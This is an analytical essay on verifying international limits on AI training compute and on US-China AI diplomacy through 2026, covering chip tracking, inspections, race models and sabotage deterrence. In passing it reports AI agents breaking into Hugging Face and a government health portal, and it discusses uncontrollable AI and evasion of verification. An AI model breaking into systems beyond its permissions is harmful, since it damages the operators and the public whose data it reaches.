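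Chips that buyers already own are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. At the speed assumed above, a million H100s working together could perform 10²⁷ calculations in 29 days. The ownership figures come from public information, so intelligence agencies may know more.

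Inspectors could also check where registered chips are. A server sends a chip a request, and the chip sends back a signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request being sent, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and running such a system in software would cost less than $1 million over several years. The system would not find unregistered chips.

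A rival could learn from a complete inventory how much computing power the country could mobilise in a crisis, and perhaps which military sites have it. Barnett warns that states may refuse to include chips in military data centres, or build up a stockpile before the treaty begins. A state that is not hiding a violation could still leave chips off the list to keep this information from a rival.

### Satellite pictures and power records

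Satellites and power records can reveal undeclared data centres. They work best for sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, the consumption of roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre of this size has large cooling equipment, which is unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square metres.

A site with 1,000 chips uses the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container and need only ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images. It missed all four below that size, though four is a very small sample.

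Power records have a similar problem. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Ansari found no published study of how often monitors would mistake other work for AI training. Even correctly identifying a data centre would show only that the site has enough power to train a large model, not that anyone is training one.

Satellite monitoring already exists and reveals only what a rival could see without a treaty. Checking power records requires help from the country's utilities and could reveal when a factory or military base is busy. Either method could fail if a state hid the equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could then escape notice, although the largest would be hard to hide.

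Outside monitoring therefore suits a ceiling of 10²⁷ reasonably well but a ceiling of 10²⁴ poorly, because a hundred chips could exceed the lower ceiling in under ten months.

### Inspecting a data centre

Inspectors inside a declared data centre can count the chips and confirm that machines are switched off. Ansari regards physical inspection as possible today. But a visit doesn't show what the chips are calculating. The same equipment can run a chatbot, which a treaty would probably allow, or train its successor, which the treaty might forbid.

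A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit the speed of connections between chips so that a cluster could run existing models but not train large new ones. Software can also classify a cluster's work from its power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who disguise their training. If monitors wrongly flagged 5% of permitted jobs, they would have 500 false alarms for every 10,000 permitted jobs.

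Network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips, could give better evidence. In the scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, a device turns each batch of data into a short code, or cryptographic commitment. The code reveals nothing about the data but lets the operator prove later that it handed over the same data. The operator encrypts the data and sends it to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. Computers there check that the data matches the codes, test whether the work obeyed the treaty, and report only the result.

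Both countries would have to trust the devices. Harack and colleagues think older, simpler chip factories could make them, perhaps with both states taking part in production, and that installation might take as little as several months. But they classify rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today, and expect the whole system to take a few years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for such a device, which would still have to be developed into a product and tested against a hostile government's attempts to defeat it.

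Human inspectors would expose more secrets than such devices would. According to Daley, an inspector could learn which sites do national-security work and how a laboratory organises its most valuable research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and protecting trade secrets. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from advanced military hardware, so that future inspections would reveal less.

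If no monitoring method is trustworthy enough, inspectors can check that the chips have no power. Barnett treats this as a last resort because the owners would lose all the income from running permitted models.

### Chips that attest to their own use

Some chips, such as the H100, can already sign a report about the software they are running, which another processor can then verify. The H100 has secret keys from the factory and accepts only firmware with a valid signature. In principle, chips like this could prove that a training run stayed below a ceiling without revealing the model or its data.

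Ansari found that the available versions did not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, and leading training runs use hundreds or thousands. The H100 also counts its own operations, but its designers built the counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that reliable meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

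Chips could also save copies of the model's weights at intervals during training. An inspector would choose a segment of the run at random, repeat it from one saved copy with the declared data, and check that the result matches the next copy. If 1% of the segments are false, checking 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. This tests whether the declared record is accurate but cannot find a run that the state never declared. Researchers still have to rule out data that a cheater has designed to pass the test.

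Rival states may not trust each other's chips. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. If the Chinese government relied on American chips to report its compliance, it would have to worry that they were also sending other information, and the American government would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, responds to such doubts by proposing six layers of verification: chip features, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. If each layer independently had a 30% chance of detecting a violation, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would detect it.

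A hidden cluster of older chips would have no taps, sensors or reporting features, so only the last three layers would apply and the chance would fall to 66%. States could also begin using those three layers soonest. Baker and colleagues concede that their effectiveness is unclear, and that violators could probably get around the technical layers until research advances.

### How a compute ceiling loses force

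Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, so a fixed compute ceiling permits increasingly capable models. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10²⁵ calculations two years after states sign a treaty would produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁵ at signing.

Nobody knows the rate precisely. Barnett reports estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.95 to 37. It takes the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete and removes the part due to larger training runs.

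| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute under a fixed ceiling after two years | Time until a violator needs a tenth as many chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.95 times | 3.8 times | 3.5 years |
| 3 times | 9 times | 2.1 years |
| 3.5 times | 12 times | 1.8 years |
| 37 times | about 1,400 times | 8 months |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 7 months |

Researchers may disagree partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes the fall in compute needed for a given capability from the rise in capability at a given level of compute. The first bears more directly on a compute ceiling, because it shows how soon developers could stay under the ceiling and still reach a capability that once required exceeding it.

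Even the slower estimates are a problem for chips that attest to their use. By the estimate Ansari cites, developing reliable meters and spreading them widely would take five and a half to eight years. At threefold growth a year, a ceiling fixed at the start of that work would allow roughly 400 to 6,600 times as much effective compute by the end.

The parties could lower the ceiling as efficiency improved. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests adjusting it whenever a model matches an earlier level of performance with less compute. But a lower ceiling is harder to check. If efficiency tripled each year, a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. A hundred chips in a shipping container could then exceed it in about 320 days.

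The ceiling alone is unlikely to stop efficiency from improving. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations, examined how many would have been possible under various compute caps, and concluded that caps alone would probably not slow this progress dramatically.

Barnett therefore expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would also need limits on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits. Some obvious methods, such as regular interviews with researchers, would give inspectors much more access to a laboratory's ideas than counting its chips would. Checking is made easier by the small number of people who can advance the leading edge of AI, because a government would struggle to recruit them secretly. This advantage would shrink if AI systems did more of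 the research.

Violators could also split a training run among many small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards. If the technique works for much larger models, monitors will have to find groups of small clusters as well as single large ones.

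### Capability gained after training

A limit on the original training run also doesn't cover what developers do afterwards. They can train a finished model further on a narrow task, use a large model's answers to teach a smaller one, or add parameters to a model that was legal when they first trained it. They can also let a model calculate for longer before it answers, which often makes it better at difficult problems.

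A treaty could set a separate limit on training done after a model's original run. The draft agreement would cap this later training at 10²³ calculations, a tenth of its main limit. A developer might still divide the work into many smaller steps, so monitors would need to add up all the training done on the same model.

Longer calculation is harder to regulate because it happens whenever people use the model. Daley calls training compute a feasible warning indicator rather than a measure of capability. Barnett sees reason for optimism if dangerous performance needs a lot of computing power each time the model is used, because only large clusters can provide it, and inspectors may already be watching them.

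If a few chips are enough, states have to prevent violations before training begins. Barnett argues that a state could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove that no copy remained. This makes violations harder to reverse than they were with missiles, which inspectors could watch a Soviet crew destroy. If a check takes six months to detect a three-month training run, the other state may learn of the violation only after it has lost.

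### Testing Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that attempts to solve one of these problems can worsen the others. A state fears what its rival will infer from monitoring data, so it hands over less. The rival becomes less certain about compliance and asks for more access. Better AI analysis helps the rival detect violations but also extract secrets from the same data. Domestic opponents of the treaty point to the remaining uncertainty and demand stricter checks, which increases the original fear.

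Checks that reveal only compliance could stop the loop at its start. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains that a zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) suggests that new tools could make AI rules credible without making states or companies reveal their secrets.

Daley objects that even a series of simple reports may show when a laboratory runs its experiments. Monitors could prevent this by issuing a report on the same day every month, whether or not the laboratory had run any experiments. The number of chips is harder to conceal, because the rival needs a complete inventory to know that the reports cover everything.

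Such proofs help less with the next step, the rival's uncertainty about compliance, because they can show that a particular chip was used within the rules but not that the state has no other chips. The rival must still use satellites and spies to look for hidden clusters. Zero-knowledge proofs are also too slow at present for large training runs, so some proposals use a neutral data centre instead. This again requires trust in the building, its equipment and its guards.

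Whether Daley's claim about better analysis holds depends on where that analysis helps most. In the earlier example, A and B could not make a deal because inspections would reveal too much. Raising the chance that A's satellites and spies would detect a violation from 30% to 60% made a deal possible.

If AI analysis brought the same improvement, inspections could reveal about twice as much for each unit of extra detection before the deal collapsed. If AI instead made inspection data more revealing without improving detection by satellites and spies, even a small increase in what the data revealed could destroy the deal. A stronger monitor can reduce the room for agreement, as Daley argues, but it could equally increase it.

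This gives governments a reason to improve detection from outside before they ask for more access. But for AI, outside detection is weakest for small clusters, which become more useful as efficiency rises. The loop is therefore more dangerous under a low ceiling than a high one.

Deciding whether verification is good enough is a political judgment, as Gallagher found in her history of test ban talks, and cryptography cannot settle it. Legislators would have to decide whether to accept a 10% chance of missing a cluster of 10,000 chips, and few of them could evaluate a cryptographic protocol. Opponents of an agreement could always describe another way to cheat. Still, if checks revealed only whether a state was complying, a government could more easily meet demands for more of them, because they would not expose more secrets.

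Daley proposes "filterability", his term for the inspected state being able to verify what monitors collected, kept and passed on. He cites work that reduced unwanted disclosure in six limited verification tasks, but accepts that nobody has shown this would hold against a hostile state. He also wants experts to test possible evasions against assumptions both sides have agreed on in advance, so that a treaty's opponents cannot invent a new standard whenever it comes close to agreement.

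A trusted third party could run those tests. In September 2026, 22 political leaders called on the United Nations to consider a body that could verify compliance with AI rules, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. Neither the United States nor China signed. For nuclear tests, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that the 1996 test ban treaty later adopted. Daley thinks a similar group for AI would have to work in much shorter cycles, and could begin with unofficial exercises before governments agree on any limit.

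## Who would gain from a limit on AI, and what the United States and China have agreed

A limit on AI would fail if one government expected to lose by it, even if inspectors could check compliance perfectly. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. He said they saw a winner-takes-all race that the United States had to speed up to win.

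### The pessimistic argument

The argument against expecting any limit on AI has two parts. The first is that at least one government will refuse any proposed limit, because a lead in AI brings power over rivals, and a limit would either end the leading country's lead or leave the other country permanently behind. The second is that even governments that liked a limit would keep racing out of fear, because each expects the other to cheat, and a secret violation could decide the race before anyone noticed.

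President Trump accepts the first premise. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters on 20 November 2026, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. The best evidence for his view comes from hacking. People in industry and government regard Mythos, a model built by the American company Anthropic, as an unprecedented cyberweapon that can break into government databases, banks and hospitals. A state with such a model could do great damage to a rival without one.

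But the United States has led in AI for years, and China has kept defying it over trade and chips. A lead gives the kind of advantage that worried Powell only if it is large and lasts long enough to be used. What a country leads in may also matter. Scott Kennedy, an American specialist on Chinese business, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see several races, and care most about spreading AI through factories, robots and the rest of the economy. If they are right about where power comes from, a limit on the largest training runs would hurt the United States less than Trump fears.

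### How large is the American lead?

Stanford University's *AI Index* (2025) compared the best American and Chinese chatbots using a ranking based on users' blind votes. The American lead fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised its American competitors. Votes measure the gap imprecisely because most users don't ask questions hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI used a wider set of tests and estimated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by about seven months on average since 2023.

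The gap in resources is much wider. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out in May 2026 that investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. Heads of Chinese laboratories have complained openly about a lack of computing power, and some have said they may never catch up. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". He was defending American chip policy at the time, so he had a reason to make the gap sound large.

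American restrictions may be widening it. On 16 November the Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. The new rules have reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models (Gulf News, *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*). They have also pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips. Alibaba is training its next main model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's.

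AI capabilities also leak from one country to another. In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Distilling means training one model on another's answers so that it performs nearly as well at a fraction of the cost. The office did not claim that Beijing had approved this. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Congress in December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

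The United States leads China by months in models and probably by years in chips and money. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks this combination makes cooperation difficult. In a discussion that VOA reported, he said the United States has an advantage, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

### Which side would a limit favour?

McGuire's point matters because a government judges a limit against what it expects to happen without one. Suppose American capability stands at 100 and Chinese capability at 60, in made-up units. American officials expect the figures to be 200 and 100 in two years, because the chip restrictions will slow China. Chinese officials expect 200 and 190, because of distillation and better chips of their own. A freeze would keep the gap at 40. The Americans would give up an expected lead of 100 for one of 40, and the Chinese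 would stay 40 behind when they expected to be only 10 behind. Both would refuse, each believing that the freeze favored the other.

A ceiling somewhat above the present American level would instead let China catch up. If Chinese laboratories reach any given level about seven months after American ones, they would reach the ceiling about seven months after the Americans did, and the American lead would disappear. The same limit can't both eliminate the leader's advantage and keep the follower behind, so the second premise is a claim about which limit negotiators choose.

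Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials expect to be offered the freeze. He told the Los Angeles Times that they naturally regard any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". American officials have the opposite worry. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department, doubts that China lags by choice and wants the United States to keep its own interests firmly in view in AI diplomacy. In earlier negotiations, such as those over its entry to the World Trade Organization, China argued that it was behind and won concessions that the United States later regretted, according to the newspaper.

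Both fears are reasonable, but they do not rule out a limit on AI. It would have to let China close part of the gap and leave the United States some of its lead.

### Would cheating be decisive, and does each side expect it?

A state that hid a large training run might gain several months on its rival. If the United States already leads by about seven months, a lead of that size has not been decisive so far. It would become decisive if AI systems began to improve their successors quickly enough for a short lead to keep growing. Many people at the leading American AI companies expect this, but nobody has yet seen a lead grow so large that a rival could not catch up.

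A hidden lead might also last longer than a public one. Chinese laboratories can distil American models because anyone can buy access to them and collect their answers. If a government trained a model in secret and kept it for its own use, its rival could copy it only by spying.

Sheehan writes that many people in the American AI community do not believe China is as uninterested in human-level AI as it claims, and wonder whether it is hiding a secret programme "in the mountains somewhere". Most of the insiders the Los Angeles Times consulted, however, took Beijing's focus on applications at face value. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand after forming AI partnerships with 28 countries, and that they expected Washington to tighten its controls whatever the two governments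 discussed.

This is good evidence of suspicion about motives, but neither government has had a limit to consider, so it doesn't show that either has concluded the other would break one.

### What if uncontrolled AI would harm both?

The main reply to the pessimists is that they overlook the possibility that a race has no winner. One side might build a system that nobody can control, or terrorists might use a model to help them make a plague. Both countries would suffer, and the one that had been ahead would gain nothing from its lead.

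Suppose that winning the race is worth 10, losing it 2, a catastrophe −50 to both countries, and a safe limit 5 to each. The leader has a 60% chance of winning. If *q* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, racing is worth

(1 − *q*)(0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2) − 50*q* = 6.8 − 56.8*q*

to the leader, which therefore prefers the limit once *q* is above about 3.2%. The follower can expect 5.2 − 55.2*q* from racing and prefers the limit once *q* is above about 0.4%. These are small risks. Plenty of AI researchers would put the real one higher.

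The result depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. The leader would race until the risk reached 15% if the catastrophe were worth −5, as a serious but passing disaster might be, but would stop at a risk of 0.4% if it were worth −500. Concern about relative gains also raises the leader's threshold. If the leader puts as much weight on the gap between the two countries as on its own payoff, it races until the risk reaches 5.8%. The same concern makes the follower keener on an equal limit, since it expects to be behind.

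A limit that preserved some of the lead would be easier to agree on. If it were worth 6 to the leader and 4 to the follower, the leader would accept it once the risk reached 1.4%, and the follower once it reached 2.2%. At a risk of 2.5%, both would want this limit, but the leader would still refuse one that gave equal shares.

Optimism works against all of this. Both countries' chances of winning must add up to 100%, but their estimates of those chances need not.

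| A country's estimate of its own chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe above which it prefers an equal limit |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1.8% |
| 60% | 3.2% |
| 70% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 7.1% |

Suppose both governments think the risk is 4%. Both want the limit if they agree that one has a 60% chance of winning and the other 40%, but both race if each thinks its own chance is 70%. If McGuire is right that China believes it can catch up, that belief makes a limit less likely, as does Trump's confidence that the United States leads "by a lot".

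A country that prefers a limit may still want to break it. Suppose that a country which broke the limit in secret would be sure to win, and would run the same risk of catastrophe. Breaking the limit would be worth 10 − 60*q*, which is more than 5 until *q* reaches 8.3%, so cheating is tempting only below that risk. At a risk of 5%, for example, both countries want the limit and both would like to cheat on it, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

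Even then, each country can still fear that the other will break the limit. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, neither would break it if it were sure the other would keep it. But a country that held back while its rival raced would face the risk of catastrophe without the chance of winning. By Kydd's reasoning, the leading country would have to be about 81% sure that its rival would hold back before it did so itself.

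The reply refutes the claim that one side must always lose from a limit, but only if the governments themselves believe in the danger, and some evidence suggests they have not. VOA reports that Trump, speaking at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, called AI "almost completely good" but conceded that it had some bad elements. Sullivan thinks Chinese officials found American talk of losing control of AI abstract and not very relevant to how they saw China using it.

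### What race models add

The example above treats the risk of catastrophe as fixed. In a real race, the risk would depend partly on how careful the competitors were, and racing might make them less careful.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known model of a race to build AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster. Each team also has a level of enmity, *e*, which measures how bad it would be for another team to win safely. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as disaster.

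Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can overtake it by dropping to just below *s* − Δ. The follower gains from doing this if *s* − Δ is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, its payoff from letting the leader win. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake it is therefore Δ/*e*.

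| Leader's margin | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | At enmity 0.5 | At enmity 0.13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 96% | 92% | 70% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 80% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 60% | none |

The last column uses the payoffs from the earlier example, in which the payoff for losing, 2, is much closer to the payoff for winning than to the payoff for catastrophe. The percentages show how a close race between bitter rivals can lead both to neglect a danger they strongly want to avoid. They are not forecasts, since no one can measure capability and safety on a common scale.

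Armstrong and his colleagues also found that more information can make disaster more likely. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance rises to 67%, because teams that learn the race is close cut their safety to almost nothing. Governments that exchange information about AI may want to begin with accidents and tests, and leave out how much progress each has made.

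On this model, a larger American lead would make the race safer, because a country that is far ahead has time to be careful. People who defend chip restrictions on safety grounds can cite the model in support.

In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a country that has fallen behind may take greater risks to catch up because it has less to lose, so a close race is not always the most dangerous kind.

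The strength of this effect again depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose that a shortcut would raise a country's chance of winning by ten percentage points. If both countries valued catastrophe at −50, a leader with a 90% chance of winning would accept up to 1.3% extra risk to take the shortcut, and a follower with a 10% chance would accept 1.5%, so they would behave almost alike. If both valued it at 0, not much worse than losing, the leader would accept 8% and the follower 22%. A desperate follower is dangerous mainly when it underestimates how bad a catastrophe would be, so the leader would benefit from convincing its rival that the danger is real.

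Neither model includes an enforceable limit as a choice, so they are more useful for deciding what a country should want if it cannot get one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals could restrain each other without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks runs an AI safety organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state that saw a rival racing to build dominant AI would sabotage the project, first by spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Because each state knows this, neither should try to gain dominance. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' situation.

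The threat of sabotage can deter a state even if sabotage is not certain. Under the payoffs used earlier, and leaving aside the risk of catastrophe, a state gets 10 from a successful dash and 5 from restraint. If sabotage would leave it with 2, it holds back when it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 62.5%. If sabotage would start a war worth −5 to both sides, it holds back when it thinks the chance is above one in three.

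A country might not carry out the threat. Its payoff is 2 if it lets its rival win and −5 if it starts a war, so it would do better to give in. It would strike only if it thought the rival's project had more than about a 13% chance of ending in catastrophe, which has a payoff of −50. Threats of cheap, deniable cyberattacks are more believable because such attacks may set a project back without starting a war, but they are also less likely to stop it.

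The threat of sabotage also depends on knowing about the dash in time. A country that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its data centres, spread them out or bury them, which would make a later treaty harder to check. Sabotage could also start a conflict by mistake, because the owners of a failed training run may not know at first whether a fault or an attack caused it.

For these reasons, the proposal works better as a description of why a government might hesitate to race openly than as a lasting substitute for a limit. It could still help negotiators, because if each side expects a dash to provoke sabotage, both will value winning at less than 10 and find a limit more attractive.

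### From Geneva to Shenzhen

When Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, Xi seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel for AI. In May 2024 a large American delegation went to Geneva for the first official talks. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to American export controls.

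In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The published wording covers only that decision, so it leaves both countries free to use AI elsewhere in nuclear command and control, for example in early warning or planning. News reports often describe it, too broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but found its officials uninterested.

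They changed their minds when Anthropic announced Mythos in the spring of 2026. Before Trump went to Beijing in May, American officials said they wanted to explore a channel of communication on AI. The summit of 14 and 15 May produced few major new agreements, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). According to a commentary from Fudan University (2026), the meeting moved AI into a more practical framework for talks between the two governments.

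In September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade talks, met in the United States and set up an AI dialogue alongside those talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's commerce ministry regards their exchange on AI's risks and benefits, held during the consultations of 20 to 23 September, as the first session. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent told CNBC he wanted common protocols for the main dangers, including runaway agents and hackers outside government.

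Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement at the end of that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two official texts, which are nearly the same. Both provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and called the subject super intelligence, while the Chinese State Council wrote "in November 2026" and called it artificial intelligence. Neither text restricts what either country may build, train or sell.

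The texts also don't define an incident or specify who will answer the call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Triolo said the channel would last only if both sides protected the sensitive information shared through it.

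In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in command of them. This went a little beyond the September texts, because testing methods could one day become a common standard, but he did not propose a limit. Six days later the Commerce Department issued the new rules on renting chips.

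The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day, Bessent announced their unwritten understanding on human control of military decisions. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems. Neither government has explained what would count as a major military action or as enough human involvement.

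It is not clear whether the AI dialogue promised for November took place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but the dialogue is a separate meeting under Bessent and He. On 21 November *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN, gave its date as 27 November. Three days later *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column in the Chinese financial outlet Caixin, still described it as due that month. Neither government is known to have announced that it met. A short delay into December would mean little.

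### Obstacles to a limit, or no wish for one?

In two and a half years, the United States and China agreed on a statement of principle, a dialogue, an incident channel and an unwritten understanding, but no limit on AI capabilities. This fits the pattern in arms control, though it does not necessarily mean that the four obstacles explain the pattern here too.

A simpler explanation is that neither government has wanted a limit. As far as the public record shows, nobody proposed one at Geneva, in Washington or in Shenzhen, so there were no talks on a limit that could have failed over unequal shares, cheating or inspections. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future," according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

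The two explanations overlap, since fear of losing its lead may be the reason a government does not want a limit. Relative gains are clearly part of the American reason. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that "we must stay ahead." But Frudd reports that Trump also told Fox News he was open to reasonable rules as long as they did not "destroy trillions of dollars of value." That is a concern about absolute gains, since he would have it even if China did not exist.

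Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks with China. A government worried about falling behind might refuse even to talk, for fear of looking weak or giving something away. If Chan is right, a comfortable lead makes communication easier, although it also gives the leading country more to lose from a limit.

Chinese motives are harder to establish. Sullivan's remark about a trap and the Chinese delegation's insistence on discussing export controls at Geneva both support the relative-gains explanation. But Sullivan also says the Chinese thought the extreme dangers were abstract. In the worked example, a follower that puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% prefers racing to an equal limit, even if it trusts its rival completely and cares only about its own payoff. Both accounts come from American officials who took part in the talks, and they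 may have mistaken a bargaining position for a belief.

The American change of mind is more informative because it followed Mythos, which made the danger look greater without improving verification or making Washington trust Beijing. Within months, an administration that had shown no interest in talks had agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. Greater fear of catastrophe moved policy in the direction implied by the main reply to the pessimists, but only as far as talking. McGuire thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most that the relationship can bear.

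The record therefore gives some support to relative gains as an obstacle and almost none to the other three. Fear of cheating and of intrusive inspectors might well wreck a negotiation over AI, but the evidence for that comes from cases involving warships, missiles and Iraq. For a fairer test, one government would have to propose a specific ceiling. If the other replied with a different number, they would be disagreeing about shares. If it accepted the number but refused the inspectors, that would be the first real case in AI of what Coe and Vaynman's theory describes.
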